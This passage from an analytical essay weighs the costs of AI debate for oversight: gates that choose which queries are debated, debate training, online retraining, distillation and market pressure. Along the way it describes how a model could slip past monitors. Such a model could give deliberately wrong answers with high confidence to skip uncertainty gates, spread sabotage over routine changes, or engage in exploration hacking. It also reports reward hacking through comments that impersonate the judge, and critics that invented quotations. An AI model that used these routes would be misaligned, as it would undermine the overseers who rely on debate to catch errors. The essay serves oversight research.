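Other results don't fit so well. When Fan's team ran the medical questions on Qwen 3.0, an average debate took 178,063 tokens, but iMAD used 521 more tokens per question than a single answer. That is enough to debate at most 0.3% of questions, yet accuracy rose by 3.5 points. DOWN averaged 1.02 calls per problem with Llama-3.3 70B, which implies about three debates in 756 problems, but it got about 11 more problems right than a single answer did. Either the counts are incomplete or much of the gain came from the way the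 model produced its first answer. If the second explanation is right, a developer could get most of the improvement without any debates.

### Waiting for the gate

Debating only a few queries keeps the average delay low, but users whose queries are debated wait longer than they would without a gate. The methods above require a complete first answer to determine whether a debate is needed, which takes 13.5 seconds to write in the worked example. If the second debater starts its answer only after the gate selects the query, the verdict arrives after about 78 seconds instead of 64. Starting both answers together would avoid the extra wait, but the developer would then pay for a second answer to every query.

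Users whose queries get no debate also wait 13.5 seconds for the first words instead of one, because the service can't display the answer as the model writes it if the gate might still send it to debate. A gate that uses only the query can decide before the model starts writing.

Published averages can understate these delays. Fan and colleagues report that iMAD took an average of 1.8 seconds on the medical questions, compared with 1.4 for a single answer and 11.5 for a debate. If 13.5% of the questions went to debates of that length, the debates would add about 1.6 seconds to the average. The reported average is only 0.4 seconds longer than for a single answer, so it seems to leave out most of the time spent debating.

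### Gates that look at the stakes

A developer can instead select queries by how much harm a bad answer could do. A commenter on *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* asked what the "top n% of tasks" was meant to rank. The respondent gave the example of a production database, which holds a company's live data, and said care matters even more if the database serves a nuclear weapons programme.

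Whether a query is worth debating depends on both uncertainty and stakes. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being bad, a bad answer would cost *L*, and a debate has a probability *c* of stopping a bad answer. If we ignore good answers that the judge would reject by mistake, a debate is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than its added cost, which is about $0.25 in the worked example. The two queries below are invented, and *c* is 70% for both.

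| Query | Chance of a bad answer | Loss if bad | Expected saving from a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who played a minor part in an old film? | 30% | $0.10 | $0.02 |
| Delete the inactive accounts from the customer database | 0.5% | $100,000 | $350 |

Gating on uncertainty would trigger a debate on the film question but not on the deletion. Gating on stakes would do the opposite, which is clearly better here. Uncertainty is a sensible way to choose among queries with similar stakes.

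Software for running models can already support both kinds of gate. *Micro-Agent* (2026), a post from vLLM, an open-source project that makes such software, describes a router that tries a cheaper model first and moves to another if the first model's confidence is too low. A router can also send queries on sensitive subjects to stricter models or stronger review. In either case, an operator could have the router send the query to a debate.

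For agents, the most obvious stakes gate is a list of actions that trigger a debate, such as sending money, deleting data, changing permissions or releasing software. Checking the list takes little compute, and the model cannot avoid a debate by sounding confident. But harmful actions don't always look important. An agent could put a subtle flaw in a minor file that a critical system later uses, or spread sabotage over hundreds of routine changes.

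Gooen accepts that concentrating the tax would fail if risk were spread too widely, but doesn't expect it to be. That seems reasonable for a bank or a shop, but more doubtful for an AI company, since the post's examples of critical work include developing and deploying frontier models. If that work used 30% of the company's agent compute, the blended cost at *m* = 10 would be 3.7 before adding the cost of the gate.

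### Confident and deliberate errors

Uncertainty gates are worst at catching confident errors, which matter most for oversight. Yoa and colleagues found that answers were right 85.5% of the time when the lowest probability in the final answer was at least 0.99. The gate lets these answers through without debate, including the 14.5% that are wrong. If all the answers GPT-4.1-mini gave without help had that error rate, they would account for about two-fifths of its errors.

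They describe this as a deliberate trade-off. A model that is confident in a wrong answer tends to keep its answer when challenged, and helpers built from the same model often give the same wrong answer. Fan's team likewise designed iMAD to skip errors that a debate is unlikely to fix. Both choices are reasonable if the goal is more correct answers per token.

Skipping debate when it wouldn't correct an error makes less sense if the aim is to stop bad answers. Yoa and colleagues describe cases in which the devil's advocate found a real flaw and the model acknowledged it, but still couldn't produce the right answer. Their accuracy score counts these cases as failures, although the criticism would give a judge grounds to block the answer. iMAD counts skipping an error that debate wouldn't correct as a good decision, and on the medical questions it sent only 35% of all wrong answers to debate.

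Deliberate errors are an even bigger problem for these gates. A model that deliberately gives a false answer need not be uncertain about what to write, so its token probabilities may be high. It can also leave out the "maybe" and "however" that iMAD counts, argue only weakly against its own answer, and report a confidence of 0.95. The gate would then skip the debate, and no opponent would challenge the false answer.

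Using a different model to decide whether the answer looks suspicious removes some of this control but increases *g*. That model has to look for errors as an opponent would, but with less time and no judge. If it could reliably spot deliberate errors, the developer would have little need for the debate.

### How misses multiply

If a gate flags 80% of bad answers for debate, and debate stops 70% of those, together they stop 56% of bad answers (0.8 × 0.7). Of every 100 bad answers, 20 never get a debate and 24 get through despite one. If debate stopped 90% of the bad answers it examined, the total would rise to 72%, but even a perfect debate could not raise it above 80%.

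This calculation assumes that debates work equally well on flagged and unflagged answers. Without that assumption, if debating every bad answer would stop 70 out of 100, the gated system could stop anywhere from 50 to 70. It would stop 70 if debates would have stopped none of the answers the gate missed, and 50 if they would have stopped all of them. A developer can find out which is closer by running debates on a test set of flagged and unflagged bad answers.

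The gate can still be worth using. If 10 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the gate flags 80% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones, it would send about 58 answers to debate.

| | Debate on every query | Debate on flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Debates held | 1,000 | 58 |
| Extra cost, excluding the gate | $252 | $14.50 |
| Bad answers stopped | 7 | 5.6 |
| Extra cost per bad answer stopped | $36 | $2.60 |

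Debating every query would stop 1.4 more bad answers for another $237.50, or about $170 each. That is too much to pay if a bad answer only wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but cheap if it could corrupt a customer's accounts. The developer could therefore use an uncertainty gate for ordinary queries and debate every high-stakes one.

### Choosing queries at random

A random gate runs a debate on, say, 1% of queries, regardless of their content. It stops very few bad answers. If a debate stops a bad answer 70% of the time, running debates on 1% of queries stops 0.7% of all bad answers.

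Random checks give almost no protection against a single catastrophic act, but they work better against a model that misbehaves repeatedly. If each bad answer has a 0.7% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of *N* bad answers is 1 − 0.993<sup>*N*</sup>, which is about 50% for 100 bad answers and 97% for 500. A model can't avoid the checks by sounding confident or by making a query look unimportant, because the queries are chosen at random.

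Debating a random sample of queries also reveals bad answers that the other gates miss. In the example above, a million queries would include 10,000 bad answers, and the gate would miss 2,000 of them. Debating a random 1% of the unflagged queries would take about 9,400 debates and cost roughly $2,400. The sample would contain about 20 bad answers, and the debates would catch 14 of them. These debates can run after the answers have been sent, and the verdicts can be used for retraining.

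The difficulty is that if the judge also rejects 5% of good answers, it will raise about 470 false alarms in the same sample. A person would have to review all the rejected answers to find the 14 bad ones, which would cost about $1,400 at the earlier estimate of $2.93 per review. The count would also vary by chance, so a later rise from 14 to 20 would not reliably show that the gate had got worse. The developer would still need to plant some known errors, because the sample can't reveal bad answers that both the debate and the reviewer miss.

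### Keeping critical work in a few systems

A company can let only certain systems take critical actions, so that it doesn't have to recognise critical queries among millions of others. Gooen compares this to a company bank account. Few employees have direct access, and everyone else has to submit a request. Similarly, ordinary agents could prepare a payment or a software release, but only a thoroughly checked agent could carry it out. Gooen suggests that governments might approve the agents for some decisions in AI development.

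This enforces the gate through permissions. An ordinary agent that wrongly treats an action as routine still can't perform it, so safety no longer depends on a classifier flagging the action. The developer can also afford a high cost multiple. If the checked agent accounted for 1% of compute without debate, holding a debate before each of its actions at *m* = 10 would raise the total bill by 9%. The checked agent could also use a different model from the one that prepared the request.

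The company still has to require the permission for the right actions, and the checked agent still depends on what the ordinary agents give it. A bank clerk can verify that an invoice has the right signatures without noticing that the goods never existed. To catch a similar problem in a software release, the debaters would have to examine the code and perhaps the history of how the agents wrote it, not just the request to release it. That would make the restricted step one of the long, expensive queries that make *f* much larger than the share of actions checked.

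Gooen also expects that if companies sold more robust agents at a hundred times the usual price, customers would by default use them for some of their most important tasks. This is likely when the customer would bear the loss, but less likely when the harm would fall on someone else or when a team with a deadline can avoid the expensive agent by labelling its work routine. The developer would therefore need to set the permissions itself and check a random sample of work that people or agents have labelled routine.

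## Paying for debate in training instead of per query

A gate saves money by leaving most answers unchecked, whereas debate training is meant to improve every answer while adding little to the cost of each. Whether training is cheaper depends on how many queries the model will answer and how much debate is still needed after release.

### The break-even point

Debate training becomes cheaper than debate at inference time once the model has answered enough queries:

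- break-even number of queries = added training cost ÷ added cost per query

In the worked example, a six-turn debate adds $0.252 to the cost of a query. If debate training adds $5 million to the cost of developing the model (an assumed figure), it breaks even after about 20 million queries. A service with a million queries a day would reach that in 20 days, and one with a billion a day, a plausible volume for the largest chatbots, would reach it in under half an hour.

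The break-even point comes later if the alternative is a cheaper form of debate. The table uses the costs from earlier sections and the same $5 million.

| What training would replace | Added cost per query | Break-even queries | Time at a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-turn debate, human judge taking 11 minutes | $3.15 | 1.6 million | 1.6 days |
| Six-turn debate, model judge | $0.252 | 20 million | 20 days |
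| One short criticism and a verdict | $0.031 | 161 million | 5 months |
| Six-turn debate on the 5.8% of queries a gate flags | $0.0145 | 345 million | 11 months |

The last two rows matter because a developer may replace a model within a year. The new model needs its own debate training, so the break-even period starts again. A specialised system with 10,000 queries a day would need more than five years to recover the $5 million, even compared with paying for a six-turn debate on every query. Its operator would do better to buy access to a debate-trained model from a company that can spread the cost over many customers.

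The $5 million could also be far too low. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training took more steps to reach its best accuracy than training with a judge alone. To keep training stable, they cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, to a quarter. Only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the other half trained it to criticise. If progress were proportional to both the learning rate and the share of the batch used for solving problems, debate would need eight times as many steps. By that rough estimate, adding debate to a training stage that would otherwise cost about $700,000 would cost an extra $5 million. For a $50 million stage, the extra cost would be $350 million and the break-even point would be 1.4 billion queries. Reaching it would still take less than two days at a billion queries a day,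 but nearly four years at a million a day.

For the largest services, then, using debate in training is cheaper than running it on every query under almost any of these assumptions. But this comparison covers only cost, and it leaves out the verdict on each answer that users get only when the debate runs on the live query.

### Debates that continue after release

Buhl and colleagues rely on online training to keep the model honest as its queries change. Debates continue after release, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the verdicts. This adds a running cost to the original cost of training.

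Suppose the developer runs debate on a random 0.5% of live queries at a cost multiple of 10. This adds 4.5% to the cost of answering (0.005 × 9), or about $0.00126 per query. A service with a million queries a day would pay about $460,000 a year. After about four billion queries, these debates would have cost more than the original $5 million. A service with a billion queries a day would reach that point in four days.

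The 4.5% doesn't include the updates themselves. Each update takes computing power, and a careful developer would test the new version before releasing it. Buhl and colleagues also note that the company needs an effective way to update many copies of the same model.

The 0.5% sample is an assumption, and it requires far less debate than the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which would have every answer and action debated. That uses as many tokens as running a debate on every query for immediate use, so the sketch's approach mainly saves waiting time.

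Sampling makes online training affordable, but rare faults take longer to find. If 0.1% of answers are bad, a service with a million queries a day gives 1,000 bad answers a day. A 0.5% sample would include about five of them, and a debate that catches 70% of bad answers would catch three or four. Collecting 100 examples to train on would take about a month, during which the service would give about 30,000 bad answers.

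Selective debate could use the same 4.5% on queries chosen by a gate. Suppose the gate picks 50 of every 10,000 queries, and those 50 include six of the ten bad answers. If debates stop 70% of the bad answers they examine, about four of the ten never reach a user. A random sample of 50 would usually contain no bad answers, and the debate verdicts would arrive too late to block any. To do as well, online training would have to cut the rate of bad answers on later queries by about 42%. That is possible, and the improvement would extend to queries the gate would have missed, but it would not help the people who received the earlier answers.

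A developer can use the same debate to check an answer and to train the model by withholding the answer until the verdict and then adding the verdict to the training data. This uses no more tokens, but the user has to wait for the debate to finish. If a gate selects which queries to debate, the developer would still be wise to debate some at random, because training only on the gate's selections would teach the model little about the other queries.

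### How much harm a single answer can do

The argument in the sketch has four parts:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model playing that well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. With online training, the error rate in deployment stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in the setting where the company uses it.

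Outer alignment means rewarding the behaviour the developer wants, and inner alignment means getting a model that behaves that way in new situations. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says in its own summary that it hopes debate can solve outer alignment, given several further advances. Online training would then solve inner alignment "to a sufficient extent in low-stakes contexts".

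The mathematics explains the restriction to low stakes. As before, ρ is the most that any single decision can lose and *k* the number of decisions between updates. Let *T* be the total number of decisions. If debate always rewarded the right behaviour, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system would grow no faster than:

- ρ*k*√*T*

The average loss per decision is therefore proportional to ρ*k*/√*T*, so making 100 times as many decisions cuts it to a tenth. Retraining sooner also reduces it. But if debate leaves an error rate of ε′, Buhl and colleagues add a further term to the total loss, ρε′*T*, which online training can't shrink. If a decision can lose at most $10 and ε′ is 1%, that term can add as much as 10 cents per decision on average, or $100,000 over a million decisions, which many businesses could tolerate.

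If one decision could destroy the company or kill thousands of people, the average no longer matters. In that case ρ is everything at stake, and the worst loss may come before the first update, when a correct verdict against the answer would be too late to prevent it.

Buhl and colleagues therefore limit what their research agent can do. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back a document like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre so that the agent can't build up a plan over several runs. Buhl and colleagues call the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research *Z*, and they assume the agent makes each of its errors as harmful as possible.

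Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.1%, so it makes about ten errors. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent is very unlikely to manage it, provided its errors are independent. If sabotage takes only one, the same error rate gives almost no protection. The developer therefore also needs to know *Z*, the number of bad actions sabotage takes, which may fall as online training makes the agent more capable.

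Retraining also works only on behaviour that the model shows. The sketch discusses exploration hacking at length, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards in this way, but they say nobody yet knows how to get it. They consider the whole argument weak with current techniques.

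For high-stakes uses, they suggest applying something like online training to candidate actions before the agent acts. The agent could generate many candidates, which would further reduce the expected loss. They present this as a partial solution, and it brings back the costs of debate at inference time. If the agent proposed five actions and debating each one cost 10 times as much as choosing an action directly, the whole process would cost about 50 times as much.

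### Whether debate training improves the answers

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues is the most direct test of the training option because it measures how well the model solves problems before any debate takes place. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both roles, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged without being updated. For each exchange:

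1. The generator writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and writes a criticism, within a limit of 50 to 150 words.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times, independently, whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is the remainder.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. They compared debate with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training in which a program checked the final answer. Training with the checker shows roughly how much the model could improve with accurate rewards.

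| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a criticism | 74.7% |
| Program checking the answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between the judge alone and the checker. Its accuracy stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and the researchers don't know why it levelled off below the checker's.

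The gain of two percentage points is modest, but the larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). About 30% of the way through training, around 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. The judge's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model kept most of its gains.

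A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so it can't stop training there. Stable accuracy matters even more in online training, which has no final step, because a reward that the model can learn to exploit would gradually make a deployed system worse.

An added $5 million in training costs comes to half a cent per query over a billion queries. If debate training gives 21 more correct answers per 1,000, as it did at its peak here, each extra correct answer costs about 24 cents. Over 20 million queries, each extra correct answer would cost about $12. No one has compared this with running debates on live queries using the same models, so we can't tell from these figures which option gives more accuracy for the money.

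In preliminary experiments, an existing model used as the critic without further training did no better than no critic, so the developer has to pay to train both the generator and the critic. Adding a rebuttal by the generator didn't help with the normal judge, but it did when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced almost as good a model as training with the normal judge and a single criticism. The extra turn costs money only during training, so longer debates are easier to justify in training than on every query.

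The team also told the generator to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and peak accuracy recovered to about its usual level. The researchers acknowledge that this is a fairly easy test, because a model may abandon an instruction more readily than a learned goal.

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which swayed the judge. With a limit, it often found real gaps in the solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and rarely admitted that a solution was right. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations. A developer that deployed this critic and trusted only the answers it didn't object to would get many false objections. The generator and the critic are also the same model, so the deployed system has practiced bluffing. The study didn't test whether that affects its ordinary answers.

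The result is not settled, either. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026, in which the generator became more accurate but reward hacking got worse. They note that even before training, the model in that experiment could solve most of the problems it was given, and they think this is why Wells and others weakened it by limiting its hidden reasoning.

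Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

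This experiment was the first clear sign that training models to win debates could help a judge find the truth. But the debaters were assigned sides, so it doesn't show that the training would make either one more accurate when answering alone. The result supports training debaters when a judge will still read their debates, and a developer could use it to argue for paying for debate both in training and per query.

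### Distilling a debate into one model

Another way to move the computation into training is distillation, in which one model learns from text that other models have written. Here the student model learns to imitate the reasoning in debates among peers, without a weaker judge deciding who won.

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate a question. They saved the reasoning that led to the known correct answer, favouring cases in which an agent corrected an initial mistake after criticism. Their most reliable method trained a second model to score each step of the reasoning, then rewarded the student model for steps that scored well.

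Across their experiments, distillation raised a single model's accuracy by 4.8% on average. They describe the result as "only slightly worse" than the full debate, which suggests that distillation keeps most of the gain from debate. The average gain was only 1 to 3% on new kinds of question, compared with 4 to 6% on questions like those in training. A deployed service receives many queries unlike its training data, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide to the gain it would see.

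It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from debate. The teachers were often much larger than the students, and a small model can learn from a large one without any debate. On school mathematics, Luo and colleagues found that their method added 1.62%, while a model that learned from its own solutions gained 0.99%.

*Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025) makes this easier to assess because it also trained students on individual teachers' answers. The student, Mistral-7B, debated GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds. Agents with the right answer explained the others' mistakes, and those with a wrong answer reflected on their errors. The table gives average accuracy over computer science, physics, biology and mathematics.

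| What the student learned from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 23.98% |
| Answers from the best single teacher | 35.21% |
| Correct answers from the debates | 36.00% |
| Correct answers, then pairs of right and wrong answers from the debates | 38.16% |

The full method gained 14.2 percentage points, but training with a single teacher and no debate accounted for 11.2 of them, or 79%. The remaining three points aren't all due to debate, since the full method also used several teachers and an extra stage of training.

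The trained student still improved at inference time when it criticised its own physics answers as if it were a teacher and then revised them. Its accuracy rose from 34.77% to 37.54%. Training had taught it to correct mistakes, but it didn't make all those corrections in its first answer. A developer could therefore still gain from an extra check on some queries after training.

Distillation can be very cheap. Zhou and colleagues used 974 debates for physics, and the student improved with as few as 100. At $0.28 each, 974 debates would cost about $270, as much as adding a debate to roughly 1,100 live queries. Training the student would cost more than that, and debates among several large models may also cost more, but a narrow subject could still break even after thousands of queries instead of millions. Other designs leave the student out of the debate. For example, in *MAD-OPD* (2026),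 two teachers answer a coding or tool-use request separately, then revise their answers after reading each other's.

These savings are of limited use for oversight. Both Luo's and Zhou's teams used known answers to decide which reasoning the student should copy. Oversight is most needed when the correct answers are unknown. In those cases, a developer that trained the student to copy whatever the debaters agreed on could teach it their shared mistakes, or their lies if they had colluded.

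### Whether debate training makes a model weaker

The break-even calculation assumes that the debate-trained model is as capable as the one it replaces. Irving and colleagues worried that learning to debate might use up some of the model's capacity, but gave three reasons to hope it would not.

Direct training often needs extra parts too. Policy gradient methods, which adjust a model towards actions that earn more reward, commonly train a second network to predict the reward and discard it afterwards. Amplification, a related proposal for scalable oversight, trains one part of a system to break questions into smaller ones, but only the part that answers is needed later. A critic could also be discarded after training. This works best if the critic is a separate model. Kenton and colleagues trained one model for both roles and warn that the roles may interfere with each other's learning, but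 separate models would double the memory needed. The developer may therefore have to choose between a more expensive training run and a somewhat weaker model.

Irving and colleagues also argue that looking for objections to one's own position is a good way to think, so practice at debate could make a model stronger. The distillation results give this some support. Luo and colleagues had another model rate the students' reasoning, and the score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to 4.07. But a model that checks more may also write more. If debate training made answers 10% longer, each query in the worked example would cost an extra $0.002, or $2 million over a billion queries.

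Their last reply is that people may not want answers that can't be explained. A stronger model trained without debate might be too untrustworthy to use, and people could still get most of the benefits by waiting for an equally strong debate-trained model, if the delay was acceptable. This argument supports accepting lower performance for a while, but it doesn't show that debate-trained models will perform equally well. A company with a close competitor may find even a short delay hard to accept.

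Irving and colleagues also worried about speed, because debate needs human judgement, while a model training in a simulation can practise without waiting for people. At $2.93 a verdict, $5 million would pay for about 1.7 million human judgements, with nothing left for other expenses. They proposed training a model to predict people's verdicts and having it judge most debates. They expected this model to need less data than the debaters, since judging should be easier than debating, but conceded that competing with purely simulated training might still be hard.

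The program that checked answers in the 2026 experiment is a modern equivalent of that competition. It needs no judge, and training with it produced a model 2.6 percentage points more accurate than debate did. A developer therefore has no reason to choose debate for problems a program can check. No such program exists for tasks such as open-ended research or summarising a very long document, where the realistic alternative to debate is a judge without a critic. Debate training beat that alternative in mathematics, where the researchers could count the right answers, but they have not yet shown that it does so on tasks where answers can't be checked this way.

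## Whether competition pushes developers away from debate at inference time

The largest services would save money by moving debate into training even if they had no rivals. The argument from competition makes a stronger prediction: developers will avoid debating live queries even when they want the extra protection. It has four steps:

1. A debate on every query costs several times as much as a direct answer.
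2. Buyers can't see the safety that debate adds, so they won't pay more for it.
3. Rivals that skip the debates can charge less, or offer more at the same price, and so take the customers.
4. Developers therefore move the cost into training or drop debate altogether.

### Falling prices leave the multiple unchanged

Token prices have fallen a long way, but this doesn't weaken the first step, because debates and direct answers are billed at the same token prices. If every price halves, the debate in the worked example falls from 28 cents to 14 and the direct answer from 2.8 cents to 1.4, so the debate still costs 10 times as much. The multiple changes only if input and output prices fall at different rates, or if the models' answers or arguments become longer or shorter.

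The amount that debate adds to each query, about 25 cents in the worked example, does fall, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured the token price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also counted the tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, because newer reasoning models write much more. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to make an index that covers models of all qualities, not only the cheapest at each level.

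| Study | What it holds constant | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmark score, price per token | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues, April 2024 to November 2025 | Benchmark score, price of the whole benchmark | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 | Capability, price per token | 40% cheaper |
| Zhu, same period | The individual model, price per token | 7% cheaper |
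| Gundlach and colleagues | Nothing: the price of running frontier models | 3 to 18 times more expensive |

Zhu's estimate that prices fall 40% a year is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 59%), but it fits with other evidence. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, or falls of 47% and 36% a year. Recent months look less favorable for cheap debates, because Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, though the interval is wide enough to include a modest fall or rise. Zhu's data also don't establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task has fallen.

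At 40% a year, the 25 cents would fall to 15 cents after one year and about 5 cents after three, if the developer keeps using models of the same capability. In Zhu's data, new models are priced close to the models they surpass, and the average posted price of models on sale rose by about 7% a year. A developer that always debates with the newest model would therefore save little or nothing per token, and would pay for more tokens if the newest model reasons for longer.

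Growth in use can also raise total costs even as prices fall. If the price of a debate fell by 40% while volume rose fivefold, the total bill would triple. According to The Information, people asked the AI search company Perplexity 460 million questions in December 2024, five times as many as a year earlier. At the worked example's prices, a six-turn debate on each of those questions would have added about $116 million to that month's costs. Even a single short criticism and verdict on each would have added $14 million. Perplexity's revenue for all of 2024 was $34 million. A search query may be cheaper to debate than the one in the example, but the gap between cost and revenue is too large for that to matter much.

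The sum looks smaller compared with the cost of human labour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete at least half the time for no more than a set fraction of what a person would charge, using fractions from a quarter down to a thirty-second. In the earlier example of an agent taking 50 actions, debating every action multiplied the cost by 9.2. With that increase, an agent that originally cost a thirty-second as much as a person would cost 29% as much, still a large saving, but one that originally cost a quarter as much would cost 2.3 times as much as the person.

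Debate is already affordable for some valuable work, where an agent with debate costs 29% as much as a person. It may still not sell, because customers could choose a rival's agent without debate, which costs only 3% as much as a person.

### Products that already run several models on one query

Some companies sell answers that cost several times as much to produce as a direct answer. Perplexity launched a feature that does this, Model Council, on February 5, 2026, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. In *What is Model Council?*, Castellano explains to Perplexity's customers that each query goes to three models, such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and a fourth combines their outputs into one answer that points out where they agree and disagree. Only subscribers to Perplexity's Max and Enterprise Max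 plans can use it, and only on the web. Max costs $200 a month or $2,000 a year.

Microsoft has two similar features in Researcher, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes long research reports. It announced both on March 30 in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Critique, one model plans, searches and drafts the report, and a second reviews it. In Council, also called Model Council, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each write a full report on the same question. A third model, which the trade publication Reworked calls the "judge", summarises where the reports agree, diverge or contribute something unique, but doesn't pick a winner.

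The worked example's prices and text lengths give rough cost estimates for these designs. The estimates assume that Perplexity's version writes a 1,000-token synthesis, Microsoft's Council writes a 500-token comparison, and the Critique reviewer rewrites the whole draft.

| Design | Model runs | Who can use it | Estimated cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Model Council | Three answers and a synthesis | Max and Enterprise Max subscribers | 4.4 |
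| Microsoft's Council | Two reports and a comparison | Copilot users in its early-access programme | 2.9 |
| Microsoft's Critique | A draft and a review | Copilot users whose administrators allow Anthropic's models | 2.1 |
| Six-turn debate | Two answers, six turns and a verdict | | 10 |

Real research reports require a lot of searching, which a reviewer may not have to repeat, so Critique could cost much less than writing two drafts.

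AI laboratories also sell models that spend more compute on each answer. Du lists OpenAI's o1-pro at $150 per million tokens, compared with $4 for input in the worked example. A posted price shows what a company is willing to offer, but not how many people buy it.

These products are good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that no company can afford to run more than one model per query. Critique, in which a second model reviews the report, is the most interesting case because it runs automatically in the default setting once an administrator has enabled Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)*, a notice to administrators, says the review happens before the user receives the report. So at least one large company makes customers wait for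 a second model's review, though these customers already expect a long report to take a while.

Perplexity also contains the cost by limiting its version to its most expensive plans. At the estimated 12.4 cents a query, a $200 monthly subscription would cover about 1,600 queries, while a $20 one would cover about 160 and leave nothing for any other service. *Perplexity's new Computer is another bet that users need many AI models*, a news article, notes that the economics of offering several queries at a flat subscription rate "aren't entirely clear". Perplexity may be losing money on its heaviest users to attract the rest.

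### Accuracy and oversight

Both companies sell these features as a way to get more accurate answers. Castellano recommends Model Council for investment research, major purchases and fact-checking. In its notice, Microsoft promises better structure, completeness and citations. The customer who pays for the extra computation also benefits from it, and can partly judge the result by reading it.

Castellano advises users to "move forward with confidence" where the models converge, which is the standard for a discussion among peers but not for oversight. None of the product descriptions mentions a model that has to argue against an answer or a judge that can withhold an answer. Critique comes closest to a judged debate because it separates writing from evaluation, but a reviewer that improves a report's structure and citations has no particular incentive to expose a deliberately misleading claim.

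None of these companies claims to run debates for oversight on live queries. A developer might still run them privately on its own research agents and have no reason to advertise it.

The two aims do overlap. Models from different companies are trained differently, so they are probably less likely than copies of one model to share a mistake or cooperate in hiding one. A customer who pays for a second opinion from another company's model may therefore get some oversight without asking for it. A developer could extend this by also asking Critique's reviewer to look for signs of sabotage. This would add a few hundred output tokens, far fewer than a separate debate would.

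### What buyers can see

Accuracy is easier to sell than safety because it is easier to demonstrate. Microsoft supported its claims for Critique with scores on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports, according to Reworked. Buyers have no equally familiar score for comparing how often services block deliberately harmful answers.

Customers can't easily tell from experience which service is safer, either. Suppose one answer in 10,000 causes serious harm, and that debate would stop 70% of those. Among customers who make 1,000 queries a month, about 30% would see no serious failure in a year even without debate, and about 30% would see at least one even with it. A developer handling a million queries a day could tell the difference much more easily if it had some way to recognise serious failures, because it could expect about 100 a day without debate and 30 with it.

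Buyers may not know which model answered them. According to the article on Perplexity's Computer, the company was criticized in 2025 for answering some queries with cheaper open-source models without telling customers. People who can't detect a change of model are unlikely to notice that it has stopped using debate. But the criticism shows that hidden cost-cutting can become public and embarrass the company, which gives sellers some reason to avoid it.

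A developer that wanted to show buyers that its debates work could pay an outside tester to plant faulty answers and publish the share the system blocked. It could also promise to cover certain losses, which would cost it less if the debates worked. These measures would suit a bank buying an agent to manage its accounts, since the bank would otherwise bear the loss from a bad action.

They would do less where the harm falls on other people. A user who wants instructions for a weapon would prefer a service that doesn't debate the answer. Ordinary users would face delays and false alarms from debates that mostly protect strangers. The second step of the argument overestimates the market in these cases, because even perfectly informed buyers might refuse to pay for debate.

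The step doesn't apply when a developer uses its own model. In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI company is checking research by its own agent, so it pays for the debates, can measure how well they work and would be among those harmed by sabotage. Competition could still matter, mainly because debate slows the work down. Debating every action made the earlier 50-action task take about five times as long, and a company racing to finish its next model might object to the delay more than the cost.

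### How strongly rivals would undercut

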